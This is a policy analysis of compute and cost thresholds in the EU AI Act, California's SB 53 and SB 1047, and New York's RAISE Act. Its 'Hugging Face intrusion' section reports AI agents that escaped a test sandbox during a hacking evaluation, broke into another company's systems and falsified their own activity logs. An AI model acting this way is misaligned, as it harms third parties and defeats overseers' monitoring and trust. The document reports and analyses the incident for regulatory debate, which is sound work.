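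The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. For a total near 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, that margin reaches well above and below the threshold, so two careful estimates of the same run could lead to different legal results. The guidelines remove another source of ambiguity by counting every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission.

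Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company that modifies it becomes a provider once it uses more than a third of that, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the number of parameters stays the same, this is enough compute to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of the original number. A company that trained Llama on another two trillion tokens would use about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP and would not become a provider.

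Suppose instead that Meta had not published the figures and the company could not estimate them. Under the guidelines, the company would then replace the original model's compute with the general threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is 3.3 × 10^24. Training on the same two trillion tokens would make it the provider of a model with systemic risk. Anyone modifying the largest models has a strong reason to find out how much compute went into them, since the substitute figure gives a lower threshold.

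The Commission's justification for the relative trigger is that training on a given amount of additional data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed amount of compute would treat the two differently. The trigger depends only on the original model, so it stays the same for a given model as the frontier advances. It is higher for a company that builds on a newer, larger model.

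This rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. When the original provider trains its own model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, however much compute the provider adds. DeepSeek-R1 would therefore count as the same model as V3. As post-training grows, it will add to the number of legally separate models only if other companies do it.

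The one-third rule also fits awkwardly with the 10^25 threshold. If a company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify another developer's model, which was trained with 9 × 10^24, the guidelines count both amounts. The modified model is then at 1.1 × 10^25, and the presumption should apply. But the company used less than a third of the original compute, so under the rule it is not the provider, and the original developer never trained a model above the threshold. This can happen whenever the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the modification changed the model significantly. The Commission says few modifications are likely to meet the criterion for now.

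### Whether to change the number

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when this is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under powers granted by a statute, subject to objection by the European Parliament or the Council. The article sets no timetable or formula for these amendments. It also does not specify that an amended threshold must be a number, so it is unclear whether the Commission could introduce an indexed threshold by delegated act.

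The Act also does not specify whether an update should raise or lower the threshold. Of the two reasons it gives for an update, algorithmic improvements support lowering the threshold, while more efficient hardware supports raising it. The relative definition also supports raising it, at least as long as the leading developers keep using more compute.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the rules, was the first major revision of the Act. It changed other provisions but left the threshold at 10^25, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no amendments to Articles 51 and 52. In a study published by the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues, who are outside experts, recommended raising the threshold, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

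Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year. They argue that a threshold of 10^25 would cover too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and would draw regulators' attention away from the most advanced models. The lower threshold could also burden research institutions and smaller developers. They note that a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for the largest training runs doubling in size.

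The Commission's limited staffing supports their argument. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 would mean more than four models per person. Rebuttals would reduce the unit's workload only after it had assessed them, and each one requires a reasoned decision.

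The case for keeping 10^25 has become stronger since the study appeared. Given Anthropic's disclosure about the compute behind its 2026 models, a threshold of 10^26 would have removed the presumption from most of the company's new models, even though it is at the frontier of capability. The Commission would have had to designate those models one by one, without a notification about their training.

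Raising the threshold shifts work from providers to the Commission. Under a low threshold, a company with a harmless model has to come forward and prove that it is harmless, using information it already has, whereas under a high one the Commission has to discover which models below it are dangerous. Erben and colleagues accept this and point to designation as the remedy for models that the threshold misses. They also concede that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to include a broader range of models. The lower threshold seems safer for a small unit that knows little about unannounced models, at least until providers can leave the regime when their models fall behind.

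### Testing the definition directly

Some critics object more to using compute as the measure than to where the threshold is set. The think tank CERRE (2025) sees thresholds based on compute alone as a departure from the technological neutrality of the original proposal, which regulated AI systems by their use. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute for now as an imperfect but practical measure and requests an optional alternative based on capabilities.

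The same delegated power allows the Commission to add benchmarks to Article 51. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out how this could be done, in another outside study for the Joint Research Centre. They collected the results of more than 30 models on four benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), difficult science questions (GPQA-diamond), mathematics (MATH-level-5) and programming (HumanEval). A statistical technique called principal component analysis then found the weighting that best captures the differences between the models. To get a model's overall score, the regulator multiplies each benchmark result by its weight, adds up the products and subtracts 5.25. The table shows the products for an invented model:

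| Benchmark | Weight | Result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.78 |

The regulator picks a reference model at the edge of the most advanced group, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the cutoff is 0.99. The products in the table add up to 6.22, which gives the hypothetical model a score of 0.97, just below the cutoff. One more percentage point on the science questions would raise its score to 1.01. To save effort, a provider could stop after the first benchmark, MMLU-Pro, if its model scored below 65 per cent.

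Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the reference model and the benchmarks every six months. Models that others had overtaken could then lose their status automatically. Providers that have already notified the Commission cannot get this through the rebuttal procedure. But the benchmarks quickly stop distinguishing between leading models. In May 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought it plausible that this had happened to HumanEval. The method also needs a finished model, so the Commission would still depend on a compute estimate to learn about a training run before it starts.

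## California's SB 53: a fixed line with a yearly duty to review it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires a state department to recommend every year whether to update the threshold, but only the Legislature can change it. The European Commission, by contrast, has no deadline for updating the AI Act's threshold.

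### What counts towards 10^26

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. Because integer operations count, a developer cannot stay below the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modification by the developer.

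A model can therefore cross the threshold after its release. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 2 × 10^25 for each of two later rounds of reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 after the first round and 1.1 × 10^26 after the second. Unlike the European guidelines, the statute has no rules on synthetic data or on how accurate an estimate must be, so a developer close to the threshold has to interpret the statute on its own.

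A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The status begins with the training run, before anyone can test the model, and the definition includes no way to lose it. A company that trained a single model above 10^26 operations in 2025 remains a frontier developer long after others have overtaken it.

Most of the duties, however, apply only to models above the threshold. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model and must tell the state about any "critical safety incident" involving it. The act encourages but does not require incident reports for smaller models. Its whistleblower rules protect safety staff who warn of catastrophic risk from any of their company's foundation models, whether above or below the threshold.

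A company that fine-tunes another developer's model is probably not covered, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough compute of its own to meet the threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but neither company seems to be a frontier developer.

The second tier consists of "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to this tier. A smaller developer that trains a model using more than 10^26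 operations has to publish little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

Neither tier has to disclose training compute, so the reports do not show which models the law covers. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that many of the best-known models may need no report, even if a larger model brings their developer under the law. Fortune reported in February 2026 that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, citing ambiguous wording in its own safety framework. Its reply suggests that the company was already acting as a covered developer, but does not prove that the model exceeded the threshold.

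### What the yearly review is for

SB 53 added section 22757.14 to the Business and Professions Code, which assigns the review to the Department of Technology, the agency that oversees the state's IT projects. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the department must recommend whether and how to update three definitions. As updated, "frontier model" should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", "frontier developer" should cover companies at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover those with ample resources. Updating "frontier developer" this way could exclude companies that once crossed the 10^26 threshold but then fell behind.

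The act does not specify whether the frontier is one of compute or of capability, and readers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether the threshold should rise or fall. The law firm Orrick expects cheaper computing and continued investment to push more models over the threshold. Its *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as an answer to this "scope creep", which would mean raising the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended that September, instead justifies the review on the grounds that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, which would mean lowering the threshold.

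Anthropic's disclosure also supports lowering the threshold, even if the only aim is to cover the leaders, because the current definition already misses some of the most capable models.

The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and align with a federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow. It must also consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. The remaining criteria are whether developers can tell early, ideally before training, if the definition covers them, whether it is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

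These last criteria resemble those in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047. The report compared thresholds by how early developers can determine their status, how measurable the quantity is and whether outsiders can check it. It also urged lawmakers to provide for changes to the metric as well as the number. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise expected that the department could recommend definitions based on capabilities, so the department could probably recommend an indexed threshold too.

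### How an indexed threshold would score

Suppose the department recommended the frontier-connected rule that Kumar and Manning describe, with a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run and updated every quarter.

A developer starting a run today would know the threshold, but one planning a run for next year would not, because the threshold depends on what competitors train in the meantime. This uncertainty is less of a problem than it sounds because the record can only rise unless someone corrects an estimate, so a run below today's threshold will also be below next year's. A developer that prepares for the duties may find that they no longer apply, but it should not find itself covered without warning. Because a long run can start in one quarter and end in another, the state could apply the threshold in force on the first day of training. If the only goal were to let developers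 know early whether they are covered, a threshold that rises by a set factor each January would work as well as a fixed one.

The rule would also be simple for developers, who would still compare their own total with a published number. The state would have the harder task of finding out the size of the largest run.

An indexed threshold is clearly harder for outsiders to verify than a fixed one. To check a fixed threshold, they need one uncertain figure, the developer's compute. To check an indexed one, they also need the compute of the record holder, which has commercial reasons to keep it secret. The figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 is an outside estimate. If it were off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the correct threshold could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 gives California no better data, so to use an index, the state would have to require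 the leading developers to report the compute of their largest runs, at least confidentially.

Whether an indexed threshold in California would align with federal law depends on Congress, which has not yet enacted a definition. If Congress chose a fixed number, such as the 10^25 that Anthropic has proposed, the indexed threshold would diverge from it over time, and the department would have to justify the difference by the act's purposes. If Congress chose a moving definition, the federal alignment criterion would favour an index.

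Indexing the threshold to the largest training run might not ease the burden on developers at first. With Grok 4 as the record, the threshold would be half of California's current 10^26 operations and would cover more models. It would rise above 10^26 only after someone trained a model with more than 10^27 operations.

### Who may move the line

An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change its scope. The committee's analysis of the July 2025 text, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a single category of "large developer", defined at first by the same 10^26 operations. From 2027, the Attorney General could have redefined the term by regulation every year, under nearly the same criteria that the Department of Technology must now consider. If the Attorney General did nothing, the 10^26 threshold would have stayed in force.

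The power had a limit. The Attorney General could not extend the law to developers with fewer resources or to those well behind the frontier. If such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly. In September, amendments meant to address opposition to the bill replaced the power with the department's advice and narrowed other provisions:

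| | Text of July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the definition | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, by passing a new law |
| Revenue test | $100 million, added by the committee as a condition of coverage | $500 million, for the heavier tier only |
| Developers behind the frontier | Attorney General must propose a response if they may pose substantial risk | A finding that more legislation may be needed |
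| Models subject to incident reports | All foundation models of a covered developer | Only models above 10^26 |
| Loss of control is reportable if it causes | Death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Death or injury |

The enacted procedure is slow. SB 53 became law in September and took effect in January. If the Legislature acted on the first recommendation on the same timetable, a new definition would apply from January 2028. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the largest training runs would by then have grown fivefold since the department gave its advice. The Legislature can also ignore the advice. Making a regulation also takes time, but it does not need a majority in both houses and the governor's signature.

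There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with legislators, because the Attorney General, who enforces the act in court, would also have decided whom it covers under the July text. But the amendments also removed the only duty to warn the Legislature about developers behind the frontier. In its place, they substituted a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that this may call for additional legislation. Legislators therefore foresaw the main weakness of a threshold that follows the leading developers, but they gave no agency the job of telling them when a dangerous ability had spread to others.

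### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. They had left their test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability.

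SB 53 did not lead to a report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The threshold here was the definition of a critical safety incident. A spokesperson for the office gave the same explanation, saying the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither official attributed the outcome to the models' training compute.

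The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three require actual harm on a scale or of a kind that the intrusion did not cause. The fourth applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the intrusion met all these conditions, and considered the increased risk the hardest to establish.

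Accounts differ on whether the law's exclusion for certain evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, had not tried to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, because the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question.

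In late August, after Snow's testimony, an independent report from the research group METR found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived their developer, but the question of catastrophic risk remains open.

A lower or indexed compute threshold would not have changed the outcome, because the incident would still have had to fit one of the four categories. Earlier bills with the same 10^26 threshold might well have covered it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Under the July 2025 text of SB 53, a loss of control that damaged another company's property rights would have been reportable. Outsiders cannot tell whether both of OpenAI's models used more than 10^26 operations, because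 Epoch AI's list ends before either of them. If one did not, the compute threshold would also have been an obstacle to reporting on that model, but the officials' explanation did not depend on it.

The yearly review cannot fix this gap. A spokesperson for Newsom told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the section on updates covers only the three definitions that set which models and developers count as frontier, not the definition of "critical safety incident". Also, on 1 June, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, the California Department of Technology stopped accepting comments for its first review.

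Arnold and Llerena would give an agency narrow power to refine the reporting rules as it learns which events matter. This resembles the Attorney General's power over scope, which legislators removed in 2025. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the existing rules.

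### Standards for all AI companies

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from four outside experts.

The recommendations on scope are much broader than SB 53. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It would also expand incident reporting and gain the authority to order a shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without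 human input.

The governor's announcement mentions dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments. It proposes wider incident reporting, among other remedies, but no new compute threshold, which is consistent with the view that the definition of an incident caused the gap.

Standards for all AI companies, if meant literally, would remove the compute threshold from the lowest tier of duties, which is a bigger change than moving it from 10^26 to any other number. This would be hard to reconcile with the Legislature's 2025 finding that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The announcement also says the independent oversight is for "powerful AI models", so the heavier duties may still need a dividing line. The announcement doesn't propose a number for that line or an index for setting it.

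Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due the same month. Legislators could therefore be considering where to set the threshold at the same time as whether some duties should have one.

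### One number in three states

The contrary view is that SB 53 works because it is narrow. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that compliance will become harder if five or ten more states adopt their own definitions. It suggests that states follow the same national and international standards, and that SB 53, despite its flaws, could serve as a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds political evidence for restraint, observing that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. Wiener made a similar point to KQED after the intrusion, describing SB 53 as a meaningful bill that the governor was willing to sign.

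This argument is stronger for the number of companies covered than for the list of incidents they must report. A report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Asking the same few companies to report more kinds of incident would add little work and bring in no new developers. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue for broad categories when the reporting duty is light.

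New York's RAISE Act, in its final version, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same threshold of 10^26 operations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with California's, all of which combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The three laws also share California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the same reporting gap exists in all three states. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two laws, but counts which companies to cover among the design choices California faces in implementing its law.

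The shared threshold makes compliance easier, but it also makes it harder for one state to change its own. The Department of Technology must consider federal rules and international standards, but its listed criteria don't include other states' laws. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, the developer of a new model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would not have to file a report on it there, but would still have to file one in New York and Illinois. If only California indexed its threshold, the difference between the states could change every quarter. To keep a moving threshold uniform, all three states would have to use the same published figure, and someone would have to be responsible for calculating it.

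## Dollar thresholds in California's SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE Act

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The effective threshold was therefore the higher of 10^26 operations and the number of operations $100 million would buy. That second number grows as computation gets cheaper, so a fixed dollar amount works as an indexed compute threshold.

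### How the two texts priced a training run

Both texts calculated the cost of computation from average prices rather than from what the developer actually paid. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used the average market price of cloud computing when training started, and left the estimate to the developer's reasonable judgement. The original RAISE Act, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces in full, used average published prices in the United States. It also counted only the final training run, excluding failed attempts and smaller experiments.

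| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | The same |
| Inflation | Yearly adjustment from 2026, by California's consumer price index | No adjustment |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations if the cost exceeds $10 million | No separate rule |
| Distilled models | No separate rule | Covered if the cost exceeds $5 million |
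| Who could change the test | An agency for the operations, the Legislature for the dollars | The legislature |

The fine-tuning rule applied to companies that further trained an existing covered model. Lighter fine-tuning was supposed to produce a "covered model derivative", which carried separate duties. But the definition of a derivative repeated the $10 million floor, so on a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $2 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, because elsewhere the bill required developers to assess the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning.

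From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the two operation counts every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts. It could have raised the operation thresholds as far as it liked, but lowering them would have had little effect once models below the threshold also cost less than the dollar minimum. Suppose the agency had concluded that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations were dangerous and lowered the threshold to that level. At 2024 prices, $100 million bought more than twice that much computation, so most of the models the agency wanted to cover would have stayed exempt.

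New York's distillation clause applied mainly to the smaller models of companies that the act already covered. It counted a small model as a frontier model if it was trained on the outputs of a larger model that met the main test. But the act imposed duties only on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have produced a frontier model and still had no duties. It would have needed to train 17 models at that price to become a large developer.

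### New York adopts California's definition

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). City & State (2025) describes her first proposal as a complete rewrite, which legislators resisted and then strengthened.

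The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, removed both the $100 million floor and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law now uses SB 53's definition of a frontier model. The amendments were meant to match California and create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", a phrase quoted by the National Law Review. These reasons concern the law as a whole, so removing the floor is weak evidence about whether cost floors work.

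A distilled model now falls under New York's law only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* notes that distillation and similar methods can reproduce much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Removing the $100 million cost floor has had less effect so far, because most runs above 10^26 operations would still cost more than that.

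### What $100 million buys

The calculation needs a chip speed, a utilisation rate and a rental price. Epoch AI puts the Nvidia H100 at 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and assumes utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent. At 40 per cent, one chip performs this many operations in an hour:

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.43 × 10^18

A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, which costs $100 million when an H100 rents for $1.43 an hour. Above that price, every run that passes the operations test also passes the cost test, so the dollar floor has no effect. Below it, a run can pass the operations test and still fail the cost test. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which raises the dividing price to $2.85 an hour.

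Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, gives readings from a rental index for September 2024 and June 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks one-year contracts, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares actual deals with advertised rates. At 40 per cent utilisation, their prices give these results:

| Date and type of price | Price per H100-hour | Operations for $100 million, 16-bit | Cost of 10^26, 16-bit | Cost of 10^26, 8-bit |
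|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, rental index | $3.06 | 4.7 × 10^25 | $215 million | $107 million |
| June 2025, rental index | $2.36 | 6.0 × 10^25 | $166 million | $83 million |
| October 2025, one-year contract | $1.70 | 8.4 × 10^25 | $119 million | $60 million |
| March 2026, one-year contract | $2.35 | 6.1 × 10^25 | $165 million | $82 million |
| October 2026, transactions | $2.74 | 5.2 × 10^25 | $192 million | $96 million |
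| October 2026, advertised median | $3.53 | 4.0 × 10^25 | $248 million | $124 million |

In 16-bit training, $100 million bought only about 12 per cent more computation in October 2026 than in the month of Newsom's veto, according to the index and transaction prices. At these prices, the cost test has not yet become binding, although it came close in the autumn of 2025. In 8-bit training, it has been binding at most of the prices since mid-2025. In October 2026, an 8-bit run just above 10^26 operations would have been exempt at transaction prices but covered at advertised prices, which are closer to the "published" prices in New York's text.

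Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, which they called optimistic, would have made the cost test binding before SB 1047 reached the governor. Cost also depends on utilisation. At the October 2026 transaction price, the same 16-bit run costs $128 million at 60 per cent utilisation and $384 million at 20 per cent. Once the cost test binds, it can exempt an efficient developer while covering a less efficient one that performed the same number of operations.

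Epoch AI estimates that hardware price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Rental costs did not follow that trend after September 2024. If they had, the cost of 10^26 operations in 16-bit training would have dropped below $100 million in about August 2026. If they follow it from the October 2026 transaction price, the cost will drop below $100 million around the middle of 2028, with the interval giving a range from early to late 2028.

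### When chips get scarce

Epoch AI measured purchase prices, so that forecast depends on rental prices catching up with them. Its data also end in 2025 and show uneven gains. Price-performance improved by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Rental prices also reflect scarcity. SemiAnalysis attributes the early 2026 shortage to soaring demand for coding agents and media generation, and to memory costs that led some operators to delay new clusters. Prices for one-year H100 contracts rose by 38 per cent in five months, so the computation that $100 million could buy fell by more than a quarter, from 8.4 × 10^25 to 6.1 × 10^25 operations.

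Newer chips did not easily solve this problem. Tunguz (2026) reports that the hourly price of a Blackwell B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for late November. At that price, a B200 would have to work about three and a half times as fast as an H100 renting for $2.74 to make a run cheaper. Prices could also reverse again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

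A threshold tied to rental prices can therefore fall as well as rise. In a shortage, a training run can become covered because chips cost more, even if the model is no more capable. The 10^26 test limits this effect because the combined threshold can never fall below that number. Both texts also fixed the price at the start of training, so a developer would have known on the first day whether its run was covered, but could only have guessed when budgeting the run six months earlier.

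Developers and regulators could also disagree about which price to use as the average. SemiAnalysis warns that posted prices often lag behind the contract market, where most of the business is done. At Amazon's on-demand rate, which IntuitionLabs puts at $6.88 per H100-hour, a 16-bit run of 10^26 operations would cost $483 million. Neither text specified which chips the average should include. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) found that the median on-demand price for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. An average across both groups would change whenever the mix of chips on offer changed.

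### Too slow to follow the leaders

Even if computing prices fell steadily, the computation needed to reach a dollar floor would grow far more slowly than the largest training runs. If a dollar bought 1.35 times as much computation each year, that amount would rise about 4.5-fold in five years, while runs growing 4.6-fold a year would become about 2,000 times larger. At Epoch AI's rate of 49 per cent a year, the amount would rise 7.3-fold, or about 13-fold at the top of Epoch's interval. If prices fell only as fast as H100 rents have since September 2024, roughly 5 per cent a year, it would rise 1.3-fold.

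The gap comes from growth in spending. The largest runs use more compute each year because each dollar buys more and developers spend more. Epoch AI's yearly growth rates, 1.49-fold for price-performance and 3.5-fold for training costs, multiply to 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth it reports for training compute. The compute that a fixed sum buys grows only at the first rate. To keep pace with the largest runs, a legislature would have to raise the threshold 3.5-fold every year, from $100 million to about $53 billion after five years.

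SB 1047's inflation clause would have done little to close the gap. Epoch AI's rate in nominal dollars, 45 per cent a year, applies to New York's floor because that floor is not adjusted for inflation. At that rate, the number of operations the floor would buy would rise 6.4-fold over five years, compared with 7.3-fold if the floor were adjusted.

Unlike its dollar threshold, SB 1047's maximum penalties would have risen in proportion to training costs. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the model's training cost, and up to 30 per cent for repeat violations. New York's original penalties were fixed at $10 million and $30 million, and the amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

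To spare small developers, though, the amount of computation exempted should grow at the same rate as price-performance. A company that never spends more than $80 million on a training run stays below a $100 million threshold however cheap computation becomes, whereas a fixed compute threshold would eventually cover it.

The exemption becomes a problem if developers can build dangerous capabilities on small budgets. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and compute also gets cheaper, the cost of that capability falls about 4.5-fold a year. A capability that costs $1 billion to train would then cost $100 million after about 18 months, and any developer that trained it for less would be exempt. Protecting small developers conflicts with catching capable models that are cheap to train, whatever the dollar threshold.

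### Measuring the company instead of the model

In a 2025 proposal for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest regulating the developer as an entity, with its spending on AI research and development as a trigger. This test avoids some problems of the $100 million floor. Research budgets include experiments and post-training, which New York's focus on the final run left out. A company could not escape regulation by training several models using fewer than 10^26 operations each. It would also know its budget before training began.

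A fixed spending figure would still go out of date. If the floor were $1 billion a year, a company that spent $100 million and increased its budget as fast as the leaders' training costs have grown would cross it in less than two years. Lawmakers could instead set the floor as a fraction of the largest developer's budget, so that it moved with spending at the frontier. Neither version would cover a developer that built a dangerous model on a small budget. A spending test would also need a rule about what counts as AI research, or it could cover a carmaker that spends heavily on driving software but has no general-purpose model.

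Revenue is less closely tied to training than spending is. The New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, the text of the 2026 amendments, adopts SB 53's $500 million revenue floor for the heavier duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this as narrower than the old spending test. A well-funded start-up with no product could train the world's largest model and remain in the lighter tier, while a large oil company would enter the heavier tier with its first frontier model.

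The revenue test identifies companies that can afford to comply, which may be all that legislators wanted from it, but it is a poor guide to which companies lead. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $25 billion in early 2026, more than 50 times the floor, so a competitor could be far behind Anthropic and still have the same duties.

### Internal prices, in-house chips and private accounts

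A company that buys computing from its own subsidiary can set a low price to reduce its recorded training costs. This practice, known as transfer pricing, would do little to help a company avoid the thresholds in SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, because both valued computing at market prices rather than the price paid. It matters more for a test based on research spending, which starts from the company's books. Legislators could address it there by also valuing internal computing at market rates and by counting affiliated companies together. The amended RAISE Act already combines affiliates for its revenue test.

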